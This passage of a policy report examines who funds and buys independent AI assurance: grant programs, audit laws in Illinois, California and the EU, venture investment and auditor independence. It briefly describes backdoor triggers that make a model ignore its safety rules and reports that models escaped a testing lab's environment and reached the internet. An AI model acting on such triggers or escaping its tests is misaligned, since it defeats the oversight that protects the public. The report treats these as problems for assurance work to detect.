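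An agency could also name the problem and leave the method to the firms. A topic such as "ways to tell whether an AI agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested" would rule out rockets and batteries but little else. Such a topic would be closer in breadth to the Department of Energy's, which now often cover a whole branch of energy technology, than to the Air Force's traditional ones. Naming the problem would also solve a practical difficulty with fully open competitions. These drew an average of 275 proposals each, and an evaluator who works mostly on drones may not recognise a good test of an AI model.

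The case for open competitions has limits. The researchers did not study assurance firms separately, and they measured outcomes for the firms, not how well the products worked. In the Cato Institute brief, they estimated that one more open competition would bring the department a net benefit of about $1 million, compared with about $1,000 for one more specified competition. They still would not recommend replacing all specified topics, because those may have benefits that the data do not capture. For assurance, one such benefit could be a reliable test that every agency uses but that does not interest investors.

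### Agencies that could buy AI assurance

An agency is a real customer for AI assurance if it uses AI systems or buys them from contractors, and has to deal with the consequences when they fail. The Department of Defense fits that description best. It spent $1.32 billion of the $3.11 billion that agencies spent on SBIR in 2018. Since 2022, the law has also required each part of the department with an SBIR program to hold at least one open-topic competition a year, so an assurance firm doesn't have to wait for an official to choose its topic.

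The firm would have to choose its customer within the department carefully. An office buying an AI system wants it on time and may not welcome a test that could delay it. An office responsible for testing, or a commander who will have to rely on the system, has more reason to pay for that test. Military work could also draw the firm away from civilian needs. If it spends four years adapting its software to military networks, it may serve the department well but have no product that a hospital would buy.

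The Department of Homeland Security and NASA also run SBIR programs and use complicated technology in settings where mistakes have serious consequences, so they are plausible buyers on a smaller scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at the Department of Commerce, could also benefit from better tools for testing models. It would be a knowledgeable customer whose choice of tools might influence other buyers, but a single testing office is a small market compared with the armed forces.

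An award from NSF or the Department of Energy would pay for the research, but the firm would still have to find a customer to show investors, either an AI developer or a company that uses a developer's systems.

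## Who buys AI assurance

No American law yet requires a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, to hire an outside auditor. The largest developers voluntarily let outsiders test their models, and one of these testers, METR, does not charge for it. In 2028 Illinois will begin to require annual audits of a handful of these developers. Far more businesses use AI systems built by others, but few are legally required to have those systems checked. An assurance firm can therefore pursue a few very large clients that will soon have to buy audits, or thousands of smaller ones that may never buy assurance.

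### What frontier developers have promised

Six companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to monitor its models and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator is then supposed to test the same controls, and this is the only step that creates work for an assurance firm. A committee of the company's board oversees the reports.

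The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI Accord* (Mondaq) points out that the deal carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. A developer could arguably keep its promise by hiring a firm for a week. In *Schellman CEO*, a November opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) complained of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if auditors had to be accredited.

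The accord's status had not changed by early November. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The group is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Federal legislation had stalled by September, when MLex (2026) predicted that more states would pass their own audit laws in 2027.

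Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host evaluators inside their companies. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, which amounts to two person-years (six people for four months), is a rare indication of how large such a job is. But nothing obliges OpenAI to hire its assessors again. METR works unpaid, so counting published evaluations overestimates how much developers spend on them.

### The Illinois audit

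Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It requires audits of any developer that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

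The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read this material on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

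The audit tests whether the developer follows the rules, not whether its models are safe. The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied and examines its internal controls. A developer that commits to little in its plan could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model. Much of this work resembles ordinary compliance auditing, so a consultancy that hires a few safety specialists could do it at least as well as a start-up with a new test.

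The Act also encourages developers to buy technical evaluations, but less forcefully. It sets no minimum for third-party involvement, but the plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer's report on each new model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. A public lawsuit by the state's attorney general is probably the more serious threat.

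A federal rule could replace the Illinois audit without ending the demand for auditors. The state can let developers comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if it requires audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The White House accord would be hard to use this way because it doesn't require anything.

From January 2027, covered developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will list those that have filed on one web page. Assurance firms will be able to use the list to find almost all their potential Illinois audit clients.

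### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI audits on 9 September 2026. Neither requires anyone to buy one.

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers and users choose not to hire one. Companies, non-profits and academic institutions can seek designation and may charge the party they assess a reasonable market rate. The law sets no interval between assessments. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish standards for auditors to apply, but legislators dropped the commission.

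The law does offer companies one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. The value of this evidence depends on how often people sue and win.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The client may pay the auditor reasonable compensation, but auditors may not check their own work.

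The register could favour large firms. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may cover that cost but not exceed it. If they covered all of it and 200 auditors registered, each would pay between $25,000 and $50,000 a year. That would be a much heavier burden for a start-up with six employees than for a big accountancy firm. Licensed accountants can also satisfy the law's reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, while everyone else has to meet new ones.

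### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses a "systemic risk", but lets them do the evaluation themselves. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The demand for outside evaluators comes from a code of practice published by the European Commission (2025). Developers can sign the code as one way of complying with the Act, but Meta refused to.

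Developers that sign must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, a developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because the duty applies to each model rather than each year, demand depends on how often developers release models that need a fresh assessment.

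Under the code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The definition does not mention fees, but a start-up that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet it. The code also requires every assessment to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Few small firms have experts in all four, so a single model could provide work for several evaluators.

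This source of demand is new. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Rule | Who must undergo a check | Who may do it | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Every year from 2028 | Usually the developer |
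| California SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors the state designates | No set interval | The company under assessment may |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, from 2029 | No set interval | The client may |
| EU code of practice | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Qualified evaluators who do not depend on the developer | For each model, with exceptions | Not specified in the definition of independence |

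The AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Suppliers will have to show that these systems meet the Act's requirements, but for most uses they may do the assessment themselves. Vietnam's AI law, by contrast, requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after any significant change, according to Cooley.

### Companies that use AI

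A bank with a customer-service chatbot may buy a benchmark from a company like Vals AI to help it choose between rival models, or a firewall like Robust Intelligence's to help stop attackers from extracting account details. It may also buy assurance so that, after a mistake, it can show that it took reasonable care.

The best official count of AI assurance firms comes from a 2024 UK government market study, which estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, with about 12,500 employees between them. Only 84 of those firms specialised in it. The others included consultancies and technology companies that sell assurance alongside other products, so most of the 524 are not the kind of start-up a grant program would be meant for. The study's £1 billion valuation measures value added, which is roughly the firms' wages and profits, rather than customer spending.

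Britain has no general law requiring AI audits, which suggests that much of this business exists because customers want it. But a legal requirement can fail to create customers. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18.

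The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such software, and each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. This makes the law hard to enforce, because officials can't easily tell who should have bought an audit. Enforcement will be easier in Illinois, since few companies can train a frontier model and most of them are well known.

### Insurers and governments

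Insurers can create demand for AI assurance by refusing to cover AI systems that nobody has checked. They usually set prices from past claims, but few exist for AI, and an inspection can provide some of the missing information. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

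An inspector that must pay for accidents, like the German boiler association, has a good reason to look carefully. But an insurer that employs its own inspectors has less need to buy from a startup. There is no reliable public figure for how much insurers spend on AI assurance or lead their customers to spend on it. The market will probably grow fastest if courts start awarding large damages for AI failures.

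Governments buy assurance for AI systems they use, as the Department of Defense might, and to help them regulate. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help assessing the risks from general-purpose models. A contract of this size can keep a small firm in business for a few years, but it can't support an industry.

### How many firms these customers could support

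The Illinois law will cover few companies. McDonald Hopkins, in *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026), expects it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of leading developers covered eight, three of them Chinese. A few more may cross the law's thresholds by 2028, so an estimate of five to fifteen clients seems reasonable.

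The amount of work per client is harder to guess. Suppose a small audit takes two person-years, like Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, a thorough one takes ten, and each person-year costs $400,000, including overheads. The figures below are rough, but the answer depends little on their exact values.

| Invented case | Clients | Person-years per client | Annual sales | Firms of 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
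| Illinois, low | 5 | 2 | $4 million | less than 1 |
| Illinois, high | 15 | 10 | $60 million | 7 or 8 |

At these prices, even the small audit would cost $800,000, nearly as much as the maximum penalty for skipping it the first time. The thorough audit would cost $4 million, more than the maximum penalty for a repeat violation. A developer that cared only about money might prefer to pay the penalty.

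The EU code adds a little more demand. If eight developers each released three models a year that needed outside assessment, and each model needed a separate evaluation for each of the four risks, there would be 96 evaluations a year. At three person-months each, they would take 24 person-years, enough to support one more firm of 20 people. Even the high estimates therefore add up to enough work for fewer than ten small firms, and accountancy firms and unpaid non-profits would do some of that work.

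A market this small would not attract many venture investors. In the high case for Illinois, a firm that won a fifth of the work would have annual sales of $12 million. Vals AI raised more than three times that amount in a single round. Auditing frontier developers could support a few good professional services firms, but a grant program that measured success by later venture funding, as Howell's study did, would probably count most of them as failures.

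Companies that use AI could support many more assurance firms. If a law or an insurer led 5,000 of them to each buy a $40,000 check every year, sales would total $200 million. These checks need less specialised staff, so at $200,000 per person-year the money would support 50 firms of 20 people. But if only one company in 20 bought the check, sales would fall to $10 million, enough for two or three firms.

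The number of firms also depends on the product. Audits take so much staff time that there is room for competitors, but one or two software companies might take most of the market for an automated test. That prospect is more attractive to investors, but it could leave buyers with few independent alternatives.

### Whether demand or capable firms must come first

Some people would create customers before offering grants. A legal duty with a fixed date gives founders and investors a reason to act before it takes effect, and Illinois has given them about a year and a half. Consultancies can move existing staff into the work, and start-ups can borrow against signed contracts. If private funding becomes available in this way, grants to the same firms would mostly replace it. But grants without customers can produce firms that are good at winning the next grant and have nobody else to sell to.

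The other view is that a government can't usefully require a check that nobody knows how to perform. The EU code allows for this by excusing developers who can't find an evaluator. The duty is therefore weak while capable firms are scarce, and a developer that doesn't want outside evaluators has little reason to search hard for one. Illinois has no such exception, so a shortage there could lead developers to hire any auditor that meets the minimum standard for competence.

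Standards are scarce too. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues judged that nobody can yet perform the more demanding kinds of frontier audit. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards only where appropriate ones exist, and to describe in each report what they could not assess. A law that forced developers to buy weak audits could give the public false confidence in systems that nobody has properly tested.

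Each argument is right about some products. The supply of compliance audits can grow with demand, because lawyers, accountants and security assessors already know how to check whether a company does what its own documents require. The Illinois law should bring them into the market without any research grant. The obstacle to testing whether a model is deceiving its evaluators is scientific, and a legal deadline doesn't remove it. There is a stronger case for spending public money on that research, and annual audits would give the firms that do it a market for the results.

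An audit law may also make the grant more effective for software that has no customers yet. The Air Force's open awards appear to have worked partly because a start-up could show investors a large potential buyer. A start-up that sells tools to auditors could likewise show investors the Illinois list, though it has far fewer buyers, and they can build many of the tools themselves.

The first Illinois audits will come too soon for a new grant program to influence them much. A start-up that applied to SBIR in January 2027 would complete its second award around the end of 2030, so its product might be ready for the 2031 audits. Any better technical tests before then would have to come from existing firms.

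## Who already funds AI assurance firms

Three firms that sell AI testing or security software raised a combined $290 million in 2026. The same money would pay for almost 900 first-phase SBIR awards at the standard maximum. A grant to a firm with that much backing would probably replace private money, so the case for a grant program depends on the firms that investors turn down or never meet.

### Venture rounds

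The table lists those three firms and Irregular, an Israeli company that tests frontier models.

| Firm | What it sells | Round announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Tests of models' hacking abilities and defences | September 2025 | $80 million |
| Goodfire | Software for analysing the internal workings of models | February 2026 | $150 million |
| Vals AI | Industry-specific benchmarks | August 2026 | $40 million |
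| HiddenLayer | Security software for AI systems in use | September 2026 | $100 million |

B Capital led a funding round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to the company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire had already raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire wants to use what it learns about how models work internally to edit and design them, so its investors can expect sales to model developers even if the market for independent checks stays small.

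*HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend the new money on securing AI agents that write code. Any company that uses such agents is a possible customer and needs protection for as long as the agents run.

Irregular's funding is harder to explain because the company works for a handful of frontier developers. SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* describes tests of whether attackers could misuse a model and how well the model resists attacks on itself. The venture firm Sequoia first invested $30 million, and a group including Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures added about $50 million a few weeks later, according to CTech. By then, Irregular (2025) had annual revenue in the millions, and it had been working with OpenAI and Anthropic since before the first of these investments.

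Brandom (2025), in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*, cited a source close to the 2025 deal who put Irregular's value at $450 million. A year later, the company was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*. Irregular, which had 50 employees, had not yet finalized that round.

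The higher figure is 25 times the highest estimate above for a year of Illinois audits, so the investors must expect Irregular to sell something else. Its co-founder Dan Lahav told Brandom that more and more economic activity will involve people dealing with AI systems, or AI systems dealing with each other, and that existing security will fail as a result. The other co-founder, Omer Nevo, told Globes that Irregular also strengthens models' defences and helps to train them. Investors may be betting that Irregular, which started with tests for frontier developers, will become a large security company. Its success is therefore weak evidence that investors would back a firm that only audits.

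It is also weak evidence that they reward careful work. Between July and September 2026, several of Irregular's customers disclosed that their models had escaped its testing environment and reached the internet. Irregular accepted part of the blame, for a misconfigured connection. Nevo said that the publicity had done no damage and that the company's work for the big developers had grown over the year. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and investors may have judged that the fault was easy to fix. But if clients could easily switch to another firm, an escape would probably hurt a testing company's business.

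Much of the funding that the press describes as AI security has little to do with checking AI systems. Armadin, which uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in a company's defences, raised $255.5 million in October 2026. Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026) reports that investors have put large sums into similar firms. RunSybil, which raised $40 million in March, uses AI agents to hack company software (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*). In December the Belgian company Aikido Security raised $370 million for AI cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Belgium’s Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence*). Armadin and Aikido together raised more than twice as much as Goodfire, HiddenLayer and Vals AI, so including them would badly overstate the money available for AI assurance.

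### Selling the company

Venture investors in AI assurance startups have been able to cash out by selling to networking and security companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. These buyers can offer AI protection to their existing customers.

The fifth buyer, OpenAI, is an AI developer. In March 2026 it announced a deal to buy Promptfoo, whose tools companies use to find weaknesses in their own AI applications. Under OpenAI's ownership, the tools may work as well as before, but they will no longer come from an independent firm.

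A firm that sells audit opinions is a less attractive purchase. Its value lies mostly in its staff, who can leave, and in a reputation for independence, which it may lose when it is sold. Investors have put some money into audits, though. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raised $15 million in 2025, but it also sells insurance, so it doesn't depend on audit fees alone.

These deals don't show how many firms looked for investors and found none. On 3 September 2025 the UK government described market incentives for investment in assurance innovation as "currently weak", without giving figures. Two weeks later Irregular announced its $80 million in funding. Weak incentives overall are compatible with a deal that size if investors want software with many buyers, or a company that already works for OpenAI, and have little interest in a small firm that checks hospital software for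 bias.

### What American grants have paid for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made 18 SBIR first awards in August 2025, worth just over $1.8 million in total. Two of them, worth about $206,000 together, went to projects on the safety or security of AI models.

ObjectSecurity, a San Diego company, received $106,412 to study what happens inside a language model when it produces an answer. The company planned to build a trial platform that traces how parts of the model affect its output and presents the results in a form non-specialists can understand (ObjectSecurity, 2025). Users could then moderate the model's answers more precisely. The project fell under a topic NIST had specified, users' trust in AI.

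ObjectSecurity already sold FortiLayer, a product that checks AI models for vulnerabilities and gathers evidence of compliance with NIST's own risk framework. It had more than 20 years' experience with defense and other federal agencies, so NIST got a contractor that could probably do the work. But ObjectSecurity resembles the older firms that, in Howell's energy data, gained least from a first award, and it might have paid for some of this research from other income without the award.

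AIVault, in Orlando, received $99,916 for an "antivirus" algorithm for generative AI. An attacker can sometimes plant a hidden trigger in a model, such as a phrase that makes it ignore its safety rules. AIVault proposed to remove these triggers by altering the finished model's parameters, without the expense of retraining it. A small award suits this kind of project well because researchers can plant triggers in a model themselves, run the algorithm and count how many remain.

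Both awards ran for six months. At $200,000 per person-year, each would pay for roughly one engineer for that time. The projects ended on 31 January 2026, four months into the lapse in SBIR's authorization, so neither firm could move straight on to a second award. Even in a normal year, NIST caps second awards at $400,000, less than a fifth of the standard ceiling. NIST makes some of the government's smallest SBIR awards, even though it has some of the government's best knowledge of AI testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

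NSF paid more for a platform that tests the robustness of AI models, meaning how well they cope with attacks and unexpected inputs. A model is not robust if, for example, a tiny change to a medical scan can flip its diagnosis. FindGrants, a commercial listing site, gives the value of award 2505703 as up to $305,000. The firm planned to use established methods when it could see inside a model. Its main innovation was a method for other models that estimates curvature, roughly how sharply the outputs bend as the inputs change, from the inputs and outputs alone.

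This could help a hospital test a product whose supplier won't share its details. It would help less with a frontier developer that limits how often outsiders can query its model, because estimating curvature usually takes many queries. The platform would also retrain weak models to make them more robust. Offering both services makes commercial sense, but a firm that repairs a model and then vouches for it is checking its own work, which California's AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to do.

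The three awards total at most about $511,000, and Goodfire's February round alone was almost 300 times as large. These awards are examples, not a full count of SBIR spending on AI assurance. All three paid for software, and none would have helped a firm hire more auditors.

### Britain's assurance fund

Britain has gone further than the United States and set aside money specifically for AI assurance. The government announced its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025. It promised to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. According to the OECD's entry *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund supports research, prototypes, pilot projects and new methods, mainly for highly capable AI systems in eight government-priority industries. The July 2026 entry lists the fund as active but names no winners.

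Most of the £11 million fund may have gone to a state laboratory. In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the centre "forms part of" the fund. If the whole £10.5 million came from the fund, £500,000 was left for everything else. ITPro's wording leaves open whether some of the centre's money came from another budget.

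Funding a laboratory is reasonable because it can develop reference methods that help buyers tell a good test from a bad one, and it doesn't need to keep them secret to make a profit. The centre will also help start-ups develop and pilot their tools, but its advice won't pay their staff. With £10.5 million, it will also compete with them for the few people who know how to test AI systems.

An earlier British scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, awarded a little over £500,000 directly to four teams that developed new ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The grants, roughly £125,000 each, were somewhat larger than NIST's first awards. The work ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are now public. This fits the spillover argument for a subsidy, but it also makes the solutions harder to sell.

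### Other public schemes

Several British programs accept assurance projects, though they weren't designed for them. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which closed to applications in June 2026, listed assurance among its six focus areas. It pays for creating an asset, such as equipment or software, but excludes ordinary running costs. A company could therefore apply for money to build a testing platform, but not to pay auditors until its first clients signed. The government also launched a £500 million fund in April that buys shares in AI companies, usually for £1 million to £10 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

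Britain has also tried staged grants for trustworthy AI, through UKRI, its main public research funder. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* lists 21 projects that won an average of about £900,000 each in the second phase of one competition. Some aimed to make AI for medical imaging or customer service more trustworthy, and others used AI to make transport safer. Such work may be worth funding, but it improves the developer's own product and doesn't necessarily create a firm that checks other developers' products.

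HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes the scheme closest to the Air Force's open competitions. Departments set problems, and small firms receive payments upfront because they often lack the cash and track record to win public contracts. The firms keep the intellectual property, according to ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*. One of the first four problems, which the National Cyber Security Centre helped to set, is how organisations can understand and reduce the risks from AI agents. Assurance firms could compete to solve it, and a tenth of the £100 million would nearly match the whole assurance fund. Taking part would also introduce their product to a public body that might buy it.

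Singapore has concentrated on finding customers for assurance firms. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that pairs assurance providers with organisations deploying generative AI. The provider gets a real system to test and a client who can describe the results to others. This may help a firm with a working product more than another research grant would.

### Philanthropy and research grants

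Non-profit evaluators depend on donors. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy philanthropists, committed about $17 million to METR, enough to fund 50 first-stage SBIR awards at the standard ceiling. Donations let METR refuse payment from developers, but a for-profit start-up usually can't accept such gifts.

Governments also fund academic and independent research that assurance firms can use. Britain's AI Security Institute made 20 grants of up to £200,000 for work on the risks AI poses to systems such as healthcare and energy grids (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Its Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). RAI UK,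 a publicly funded network for responsible AI, divided about £200,000 among 11 collaborations (RAI UK, 2026). Grants of that size can pay for a workshop or a short study, but not a start-up's first year.

### Which firms are short of money

Firms that sell security software to businesses are well funded as a group. They have many possible customers, investors who want to back them and large companies that want to acquire them. Howell found that first awards help firms less when venture capital is plentiful, so these firms are a poor use of grant money. Testing companies can also raise plenty of money once frontier developers are paying them, as Irregular did.

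Few audit firms with ordinary business clients will ever interest venture investors, but most don't need them. Two experienced auditors can start with one client, use the fees to hire a third auditor, and grow as work comes in. Consultancies have long grown this way, and Britain already has hundreds of firms that supply AI assurance. To grow, such a firm usually needs more contracts, which a research grant doesn't provide.

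A firm with a new testing method and no customers probably does struggle to raise money, particularly if investors don't already know its founders. But software prototypes are often cheap, so the firms that most need a grant are those with unusually expensive experiments. For example, EquiStamp's "hard mode" cybersecurity benchmark would cost too much for a first award, and investors might not fund it because a leak of its questions could ruin it.

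Venture investors are unlikely to fund, at any stage, a test that is most useful when every evaluator can copy it, such as a method for detecting deception in AI models. The realistic funders for that work are governments, donors and developers, though funding from developers could compromise its independence.

No study appears to compare AI assurance firms that won public grants with similar firms that lost. Such a study would need far more firms than these schemes have funded. Howell found that winning a grant increased the share of firms that raised venture capital from 10% to 19%. A simple comparison would need about 240 winners and 240 losers to have a good chance of detecting an effect that large. The British government's market study found only 84 specialised AI assurance firms in the country.

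## Whether a funded firm can stay independent of the developers it checks

A developer that dislikes an auditor's report can hire someone else next year, limit what the next auditor sees, keep the report private or buy the auditing firm. An auditor who knows this may soften a conclusion without being asked. A public grant to a start-up removes some of this pressure for a while, so the grant's value depends on which kinds of pressure matter most.

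### Five parts of independence

Payment is the most familiar threat to independence. Suppose the start-up with the cheating detector earns most of its income from one developer. Its software flags 20 of 100 test sessions, of which eight are clearly cheating and 12 are ambiguous. The firm could defend a cheating rate of 8% or 20%, but it will find the arguments for 8% more persuasive because it wants to keep its client.

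Brundage and colleagues say that an audit firm should not depend on any one client for a material share of its revenue. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. To stay under 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of equal size. If the Illinois audit law covers five to fifteen developers, at most two firms could stay under that limit by auditing frontier developers alone. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher in AI, and point out that a firm can also take clients that are not frontier developers.

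Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on its findings, the developer can still choose a gentler auditor next time. Companies that issue bonds likewise choose which agencies rate them. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that already lean in the issuer's favour. The pattern is strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate, and the bonds with inflated ratings default more often. AI models are at least as hard to rate as complex bonds. Developers also choose whether to have a check at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes outside assessments as something its members use where appropriate.

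Owning part of a developer can compromise a checker's independence, because the owner loses money when a harsh report hurts the developer. This applies to individuals as well as companies. Many AI experts hold shares in a developer they used to work for, and they may be unable to sell them quickly while the developer is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

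A developer can influence a result by limiting access, even without paying the evaluator. An evaluator who gets a new model for three days may honestly report no dangerous behaviour when a month of testing would have found some. Even METR, which works unpaid, needs a developer's permission to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor should count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason.

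A developer that controls publication can commission several assessments and release only the ones it likes. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for filing a false report, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

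Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement audit system. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved them to the new system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

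In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, measured by how close an auditor's readings came to the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. When the researchers sent the colleges to plants under the old system as well, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it.

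The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

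Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They suspect that some would fail alone, because without repeat visits an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still win business. Their one clue about the effect of paying for accuracy is that reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped when the bonuses began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonuses at once, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

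How much of this applies to AI depends on the type of check. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number, and a second evaluator can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model. But two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is sound, and there is no true reading against which to compare their judgments. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. The experiment had 42 active audit firms in its first year, but in AI, a specialist in biological weapons can't take over a study of deception.

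Gujarat's regulator also had the power to penalize plants. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. More honest reports reduced pollution because the plants expected the regulator to act on them.

### Who pays the rating agencies

Brundage and colleagues want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from developers paying their own auditors. They list several alternatives, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence, some of it from credit ratings.

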